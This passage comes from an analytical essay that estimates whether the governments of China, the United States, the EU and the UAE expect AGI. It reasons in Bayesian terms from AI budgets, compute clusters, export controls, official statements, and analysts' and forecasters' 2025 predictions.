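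According to Reuters, the team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names with matching identity cards. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. People involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb.

The secrecy was incomplete. Seven months before the Reuters story, Recorded Future had pointed to Chinese patents on two ways of producing EUV light, one from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the other from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. The patents showed that China was working on the problem, but not how far it had got. The false names protected that information, which Reuters eventually learnt from people who knew about the project.

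Beijing has therefore shown that it is able and willing to run a secret technology programme, which makes the absence of any announced AGI project less reassuring. Like the Big Fund, the EUV programme is poor evidence of a belief in AGI, since self-reliance is reason enough for it. It had been running for about six years, so it started well before ChatGPT. It is also a better precedent for a secret research team than for a secret mobilisation, since an EUV machine uses only about a megawatt, roughly as much as 700 accelerators.

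## What does the same method say about the United States and other states?

An analyst's guesses about what China's leaders expect from AGI are hard to check because the leaders haven't said. Several US officials have said what they expect, so an analyst can first guess from US spending and then compare the guesses with the officials' statements.

### Guessing from the money

Suppose the analyst knows what the US government spends on AI but has never read a speech by an American official. She starts with a 20% probability that the government's leaders expect AGI within ten years.

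Under President Biden she would have found little federal spending on AI. Federal agencies asked for $3.1 billion for AI research in fiscal 2024, according to *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities* (Petersen, 2026). The Pentagon's AI request more than doubled in three years, but only to $1.8 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Even if these figures don't overlap, together they come to less than a thousandth of federal spending that year. She might think that 50% of governments that expected AGI would spend this little, and that 70% of other governments would. Her probability that the government expected AGI would then fall to about 15%.

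Stargate looked much bigger, but an analyst who asked whose money it was would treat it as company spending and learn almost nothing from it about Trump or Biden. On 21 January 2025, his first full day in office, President Trump stood in the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, were to provide the initial equity. Trump mainly offered to help them get electricity, and builders had started on the first site, in Texas, before he took office.

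Trump's civilian budgets are more interesting because he seemed to be sacrificing other science for AI. For 2026 he proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, but keeping its AI and quantum funding at current levels, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Those fields' share of the agency's budget would have more than doubled. Scientific American (2026) reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later promised $5 billion for AI in science from the Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding fell. However, Trump wanted to spend less on climate and clean-energy research anyway, so cutting it wasn't a sacrifice for him.

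In November 2025 Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the sums are much smaller than that suggests. The White House's 2027 budget proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). The six largest hyperscalers spend that much about every 14 hours. The Genesis awards described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) include projects on chemical separations and underground geology, which need good scientific software more than AGI.

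The Pentagon's plans are the hardest to dismiss. According to MeriTalk, its request, apparently also for 2027, included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. Of that, $46 billion was for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". S&P Global estimates that a data centre costs $25 billion to $30 billion a gigawatt, so $46 billion would buy one of 1.5 to 1.8 gigawatts. But an "arsenal" could also mean software, contracts and many smaller machines.

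The Pentagon also wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Only $1 billion of this was in the base budget, so most of it was far from certain. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the money for drones and counter-drone weapons was going into existing systems and technologies, so a general could support the whole request without having thought about AGI.

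If the analyst thinks that 50% of governments that expected AGI would ask for such an arsenal, and 40% of other governments would, her probability that Trump's government expects AGI rises from 20% to about 24%. She would conclude from the money alone that Biden's government treated AI as one research field among many, that Trump's badly wanted military AI, and that neither was trying to build AGI itself. She would also think Trump's officials somewhat more likely than Biden's to expect AGI soon.

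### What Biden's advisers expected

The record suggests she would have ranked the two administrations in the wrong order. Transformer reports that key Biden officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Three ideas spread in American policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, disliked the term AGI but told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that systems fitting it would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He said his team had been building a foundation for something that would come after they left office.

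Officials looking back may exaggerate their foresight, and Transformer's article argues that AI companies oversold the race with China, so Transformer has a reason to stress the companies' influence. But the two accounts agree with each other and with what the officials did. Biden himself left much less evidence of what he expected.

This belief did not show up in the budget partly because the officials acted on it through export controls, which cost the Treasury almost nothing. American chip companies bore most of the cost in lost sales. But an analyst watching the controls instead of the budget could not have been sure of the motive. The first set came a month before ChatGPT was released, and keeping advanced chips away from Chinese weapons designers was reason enough to impose them.

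The other reason is that American companies were already building. In the earlier model, a government wants (pV + B)/c − 1 units of compute. If its country's companies already own k units that it could use when it needed to, it has to buy only

g = max(0, (pV + B)/c − 1 − k).

The convert, the gambler and the industrialist each want 9 units, so if k is 12 they all buy nothing. The zealot wants 49 and still buys 37. Low federal spending is therefore evidence that the US government is not a zealot, but not evidence against an ordinary belief in AGI. Chinese companies own less compute, so k is smaller in China, and low state spending there would be somewhat better evidence against an ordinary belief.

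### Trump's divided officials

Trump's advisers disagreed with Biden's and with one another. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, thought winning the race meant getting the world to use American technology. But Jacob Helberg, who as a commissioner had warned that China was racing to AGI, became an under secretary of state. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent fears a China with superintelligence, according to Matt Sheehan.

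| Officials | Her probability after seeing the spending | What the record suggests | Was she right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI advisers | 15% | AGI within a few years, and decisive | No |
| Krishnan and Sacks | 24% | AGI is not imminent, and exports decide the race | Yes, but the spending had moved her the wrong way |
| Helberg and Bessent | 24% | AGI or superintelligence matters enormously, with no clear date | Hard to tell |

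She was right about Krishnan and Sacks only because she started with a low probability. She also had to give everyone in the administration the same 24%, because the administration has one budget even when its members disagree.

Export policy would have been a better guide to Trump's government too. In December 2025 Trump offered to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Leaders who expected a decisive AGI within three years would have been unlikely to do that. Suppose the analyst starts with a 6% probability that the administration's leaders expect this. If she thinks 15% of leaders who expect it would have made the offer, and 50% of those who don't, her probability falls to about 2%. But in November 2026 the same administration restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. It may have become more worried about AGI as models improved, or about hacking and weapons.

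Budgets also change too slowly to keep up with this White House's changes in AI policy. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI oversight less than two weeks after postponing a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

American officials' words are no easier to interpret than Chinese officials' words. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. Giella reports that the order defines the new term as whatever an existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people set, so it would include a spam filter. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, it said that the mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames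 Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

A Chinese analyst who counted "Super Intelligence" in American documents would find an enormous increase that autumn and could easily conclude that Washington had come to believe in AGI. The term poses the same problem as *tongyong*, except that Americans have published a definition. The order is weak evidence that Trump is impressed by current AI, since it also describes today's systems as the start of a "new era". In early December he added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

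### The Commission's race and the Pentagon's committee

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" and a "DX" rating for items in the AI supply chain, which would put those items among the government's highest priorities. The recommendation included no dollar amount.

Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found no evidence behind the proposal. The full 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. Obsolete also found basic mistakes about the technology, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

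The Commission received classified briefings, so its members might have known more than they could publish. But Michael Kuiken, who proposed the project to his colleagues, gave a different reason for it. He told Axios that they should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. That can be a sensible reason to pursue the project as a precaution, but it isn't evidence of what China is doing, because it would apply equally if China were doing nothing.

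Such claims had also come from people who stood to benefit from them. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

Congress did write AGI into defence law, on a much smaller scale. Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its members must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, prepare a policy for adopting and controlling it, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Their report is due by 31 January 2027. The committee is senior, with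 the Deputy Secretary of Defense as a co-chair, but it has no dedicated staff or budget and needs to meet only once every three months. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that it had been set up.

Section 1535 is good evidence that some legislators think AGI is possible and worth planning for, but poor evidence that Congress as a whole thinks it is near, because members vote on the whole defence act at once and gave up nothing to include this clause. An outsider searching American budgets for "AGI" would miss the $46 billion arsenal, just as one searching Chinese budgets would miss the largest clusters.

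Pentagon leaders are clearly in a hurry, but that doesn't show what they think about AGI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. He was setting out a strategy for military AI, and anyone who expects the next war to depend on drones and software would want military AI quickly.

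### How do Chinese observers read American spending?

Most English-language accounts of Chinese reactions to American spending are second- or third-hand. The physicist Steve Hsu met investors, researchers and officials in China in 2024. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the writer Gwern Branwen summarised Hsu as saying that nobody he met was interested in an arms race. According to this summary, the people Hsu met were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and make more money from it. As Gwern described their view, the Americans could race ahead with their "fantasies of AGI in a few years".

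If that is what Hsu's contacts thought, they were probably right about the American laboratories, whose executives did expect AGI soon, but too quick to generalise. "The Americans" also included people like Krishnan, who did not expect it soon. Yang Jianlei's June 2026 article in *Hongqi Wengao* makes a similar mistake by treating the build-up of computing power as a Western habit, when a few companies are responsible for most of it. Western writers can encourage this mistake. Brookings warns that the spending could pull the rest of the American economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI", which a reader in Beijing might take for a national decision.

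Observers can also mistake the kind of race a state is running. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai soon afterwards complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. For Sacks, dominance largely meant selling American chips and software everywhere. A Chinese official who read the same sentence as a plan to reach AGI first would be making Helberg's mistake from the other side, by taking a rival's general ambition for a specific one.

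These examples are too few to show that Chinese analysts usually read America this way. The Chinese state's own analysts may write quite different things in papers that foreigners never see.

### Brussels and Abu Dhabi

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each planned to have about 100,000 advanced chips. An analyst who treats big clusters as a sign of AGI belief would suspect that the Commission expected AGI. Von der Leyen seemed to confirm this in May, when she said that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050 but would now do so in 2026.

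However, the Commission had not yet chosen a site for a single gigafactory, so none could have opened by then. Someone acting on that forecast would have rented every available chip. Von der Leyen's timetable makes more sense if the main aim was sovereignty, so that European companies and researchers would not have to depend on American clouds. Prestige would also explain it, since she announced the fund at an international AI summit in Paris. Either aim would have made the spending reasonable even if she had never mentioned human reasoning.

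Computing capacity per person is a poor measure of how strongly a state believes in AGI. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, or roughly 450 watts for each of the country's 11 million or so people. The International Energy Agency forecasts 100 gigawatts for the United States in 2030, or about 290 watts per person. By this measure, a single planned campus would make the Emirates a stronger believer in AGI than the United States.

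But the Emirates has cheap energy and plenty of capital, and it wants its economy to depend less on oil. American companies are expected to use much of the campus, so its owners can earn rent whether their tenants are building AGI or running ordinary services. Hosting American chips also gives the US government a reason to care about the country's security. Expecting AGI might give an Emirati leader another reason to approve the campus, but these reasons would have been enough without it.

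## Why do analysts with the same evidence disagree about China?

Analysts who disagree about China's AGI ambitions often cite the same policies. In 2025 Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, wrote in The Wire China that the AI+ programme showed that the government was putting adoption first. That October the Jamestown Foundation cited a new version of the programme as a sign that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy.

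### The case against a race

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won its staged debate of early 2025, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and AI was only one of many technologies they cared about. The believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had brought AI more attention from China's leaders. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of the company's success. The sceptic replied that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD, and that a premier's attention may not last. For example, Li Keqiang courted Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2013, but regulators cracked down on the company years later.

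Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh rely more on what Chinese experts think. They report that most influential policy advisers regard today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also find it unclear whether China's leaders want AGI, since the leaders have never made it a national target. In their view, the AGI race is among American companies.

These arguments are strong evidence that China had not begun a Manhattan Project for AGI by 2025, because a mobilisation on that scale would have been hard to miss. They are weaker evidence of what China's leaders privately expect, which may differ from what their advisers think.

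### The case that AGI is already the goal

The Jamestown Foundation infers China's interest in AGI from a series of official statements and policies. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should venture into AI's uncharted areas. In 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to support AGI research, and in April 2025 Shanghai started a programme with AGI subfields that included robotics and brain-inspired AI. The AI+ document of August 2025 set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown thinks applications support AGI research, so it doesn't treat adoption targets as a sign of indifference to AGI.

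Counting local programmes is useful because an analyst who reads only Politburo readouts would miss them. But several of the steps Jamestown counts don't mention AGI. Jamestown treats Xi's 2018 speech as presupposing AGI ambitions, although he did not use the term. It also counts a June 2025 ministry meeting about "general large models", although the Five-Year Plan treats these separately from AGI. It calls the abilities in the AI+ document "AGI-adjacent". The remaining evidence is mostly about what scientists and city governments want.

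*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China is pursuing human-level AI by several routes at once, while American companies have mostly bet on language models. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three routes: large models trained on data, machines that learn by acting, and imitation of the brain. Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, compares China's achievements in language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for exploring general AI in "multiple ways". Officials are already trying one of these approaches in Wuhan, and CSET reports plans to extend the experiment nationwide.

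Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese research papers on the subject. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and picked out 24 of the other 63 as examples of work on problems that stop language models from becoming general. One describes an agent that acts in a three-dimensional world, which looks like another route to AGI. But others are about cheaper ways to fine-tune language models or adapt them to specialised subjects, and a researcher could do that work while believing language models are the best route.

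Hannas and colleagues, like Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh, report that influential Chinese scientists doubt language models alone will lead to AGI. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh take this as a reason why China isn't racing, while Hannas and colleagues take it as a reason to look for AGI projects outside language models. Both could be right if Chinese leaders think AGI is possible and worth some research, but far off.

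Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that the US cooperate with China on AI risks, while Hannas and colleagues recommend that the US fund alternative routes to general AI and watch Chinese research more closely.

### Several races, or a worry about control

Brookings described China in 2026 as racing to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into physical products. For example, Moonshot developed a way to train a model that runs on 4-bit numbers, which saves memory. Brookings attributes this approach partly to the shortage of chips and partly to government policy. However, a laboratory that wanted AGI and couldn't buy enough chips would also work on efficiency. Brookings also mainly describes companies, so its account could be correct whatever the Politburo expects.

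VandeHei writes about the government, which he describes as obsessed with control and AI adoption. China's over-60 population is nearly as large as the entire US population, which helps explain the country's interest in robots. But youth unemployment is 19%, and VandeHei thinks angry young people with powerful AI could threaten the regime. Leaders with these worries would want to spread AI and supervise it closely, whether or not they expected AGI.

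Confidence in that supervision may also explain why Chinese officials seem calm about AGI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Someone who thought this would work might expect AGI soon without fearing it.

Some people in China's policy world are unenthusiastic even about ordinary AI. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao sees little benefit from AI outside the technology industry, especially in America. An official who agreed with Jiang would have doubts about AI+, let alone a race to AGI.

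### Where the arguments part

| Account | What it means by AGI | Whose aims it describes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | AI that surpasses people in essentially all cognitive work | Leaders, laboratories and investors, separately | Official texts, funding and chip clusters |
| The Wire China | AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Leaders and their advisers | Plans, advisers' views and the lack of a big AGI project |
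| Jamestown Foundation | Human-level AI, but also general models and agents | The Party and state as one system | Official texts |
| Hannas and colleagues | AI with most human cognitive skills, by any route | Scientists and the governments that fund them | Scientists' statements and papers |
| Brookings | Human-level AI as a turning point in history | Mainly companies | Products and models |
| VandeHei | Superintelligence | The regime | The Five-Year Plan and domestic problems |

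Analysts disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Nobody denies that Beijing wants general-purpose models and agents, so if those count as AGI, the sceptics would have to agree that China is pursuing it.

Analysts also disagree about whether a company's beliefs are evidence of the state's. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation takes this as a sign that the Party and state see general intelligence as attainable, because it thinks they mobilise companies and laboratories together. ChinaTalk treats founders' dreams and officials' priorities as separate, so it would take Wu's statement as evidence about Alibaba, not the state. ChinaTalk is probably closer to the truth, since Wu also has a commercial reason to promote AGI: Alibaba sells cloud computing.

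Jamestown relies on texts and says little about how much money is going to AGI, while ChinaTalk's sceptic gives more weight to money and chips. Qian gives a reason to distrust counts of the term AGI, whether they are high or low. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described an AI system that feeds records of its own work back into training. The institute said the system had found over 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Many Americans would call this a step towards self-improving AI, but the institute presented it in the language of AI+.

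Analysts also start from different assumptions. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every AI development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as moving in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the country's technology and economy. An analyst who expects such cycles may see the burst of official support after DeepSeek's success as temporary, while one who sees a steady climb since 2017, as Jamestown does, will see it as the next step towards AGI.

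### How small differences add up

Suppose two analysts, Anna and Ben, want to know whether China's leaders are deliberately working towards AGI. Both start with a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and assign a likelihood ratio to each of the same four pieces of evidence. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption targets in AI+ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips | 2 | 3 |
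| Limits on buying Nvidia's H200 | 0.7 | 1 |
| The Five-Year Plan's line about exploring AGI | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| All four multiplied | 1.01 | 4.05 |
| Final probability | 25% | 57% |

Anna thinks leaders who wanted AGI would have set targets for AGI itself and bought every H200 they could. Ben thinks that adoption helps pay for AGI research, and that patient leaders would protect Chinese chipmakers even if they wanted AGI.

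Ben's ratios are all higher than Anna's. None is more than 1.5 times hers, but multiplied together they come to four times her total. This is one reason such arguments seldom end. If Anna persuaded Ben to accept her ratio for the adoption targets, his probability would fall only from 57% to 47%.

Their starting points could matter just as much. Someone who accepted all of Ben's ratios but started at 10% would finish at 31%. Someone who started at 57% and accepted all of Anna's ratios would finish at 57%, the same as Ben, despite disagreeing with him about every piece of evidence.

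Both analysts have also made a mistake by multiplying all four ratios as if the pieces of evidence were independent. When two of them may have a common cause, the correct rule is

ratio for both = ratio for the plan × ratio for the cluster, given the plan.

The Five-Year Plan also encouraged officials to explore very large computing clusters. Once Ben knows this, a big cluster should surprise him much less, even if the leaders don't care about AGI. He might put the chance of seeing one at 90% if they are working towards AGI and 75% if they aren't. The cluster's ratio is then 1.2 instead of 3, and his final probability is 35%. If Anna cuts her ratio from 2 to 1.1, she ends at 16%. The gap between their probabilities shrinks from 32 percentage points to 19.

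Pieces of evidence against a belief in AGI can also share a cause. If the adoption targets and the H200 limits both come from a general wish to help Chinese industry, Anna has counted that wish twice by treating them as independent evidence.

### Testing the predictions of 2025

Analysts can easily fit an explanation to events after they happen, so predictions made in advance are a useful check. At the end of its debate, ChinaTalk wrote that there might be a shift if "the government or major investors" began radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. The two signs together would be more convincing than either alone, because industrial policy could explain a giant cluster and diplomacy could explain a dramatic warning, but neither explains both well.

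Investors have changed the most. In 2024 the venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI "delusional", but by February 2025 he said DeepSeek had almost made him a believer. Even so, ChinaTalk pointed out that no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. In 2026 investors put far more money into the leading laboratories, although they may just expect good profits from chatbots and coding tools.

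The laboratories' tone has changed somewhat too. Thompson reports that experts' certainty that China wasn't AGI-pilled is weakening, partly because of a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which Liang was set on building AGI. Liang had said as much publicly before, so the transcript mainly shows that he tells investors the same thing in private. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who thinks Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

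The government shows less sign of change. Even if each of the 100,000 chips in Zhengzhou were as fast as an H200, the cluster would provide about 99 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is under 4% of the AI capacity China reported for September 2026, if the official total uses the same precision. In July, Xi gave his first keynote at Shanghai's World AI Conference, which was in its ninth year, according to Graylin and colleagues. But he talked about openness and human control. The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" is a clearer change of tone, but it comes from a much less authoritative source.

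In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, China recognizes the importance of AGI by mid-2026 and consolidates its AI work around one company. It sends all the new chips it makes or smuggles in to a single site, which has millions of GPUs and about 10% of the world's AI computing power.

This has not happened. China's accelerators are still spread over dozens of large sites, and the Zhengzhou cluster is at most a twentieth of the size described in the scenario. Beijing was still limiting purchases of the H200 that summer. The scenario correctly predicted that a shortage of computing power would hold Chinese laboratories back, but not how the government would respond.

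| Sign | Named by | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors put much more money into AGI laboratories | ChinaTalk | Appeared, though perhaps for profit |
| The government radically centralises resources | ChinaTalk | Ambiguous: one large cluster, shared by many users |
| The government changes its tone | ChinaTalk | Ambiguous: a warning in a Party journal, but little from the top |
| All new chips go to one site | *AI 2027* | Has not appeared |
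| The state consolidates AI work around one company | *AI 2027* | Has not appeared, though DeepSeek is now partly state-owned |

The failed forecast is better evidence against a race than against a slower pursuit of AGI. Suppose an analyst had thought it 25% likely that Beijing would start a race by mid-2026. Because building takes time, she might see a 50% chance that no such site would appear by December even if Beijing were racing, and a 95% chance if it were not. Her probability of a race would then fall to 15%. If she had instead given 25% to a patient pursuit of AGI, she might see a 90% chance of no site with such a pursuit and 95% without it, and her probability would fall only to 24%.

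The Jamestown Foundation also predicted that Beijing would set more detailed targets for computing, model abilities and the use of agents. The industry ministry's 2030 computing target fits this prediction. But a government that only wanted ordinary AI would set computing targets too, so the prediction's partial success does little to settle the argument.

Beijing's reported interest in limiting foreign access to China's best models may be a sign of a shift, but this is still unclear. In July 2026, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not have heard yet, that officials may disagree with one another, or that the planned limits may be narrower than they sound. That month, ChinaTalk was still outlining different ways Beijing might react to a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's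 Mythos. In one, regulators start checking models for hacking ability as well as political content.

The strictest advance test comes from a question on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* lists five criteria and requires at least three of them by the end of 2026:

- a national AGI goal with a rough date
- three statements by top leaders that treat AGI as likely and transformative
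- a national AGI programme or body
- an official policy on the extreme risks of AGI
- a major mobilisation of resources that officials justify by AGI

Ten traders put the chance at 40% in December 2025. A year later, none of the criteria seems clearly satisfied. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI but gives no date, and the *Qiushi* article is not a government document.

All five of the Manifold question's criteria depend on officials talking about AGI or something close to it. If the leadership spent a trillion yuan on chips for AGI and called it industrial policy, the correct answer would still be no.
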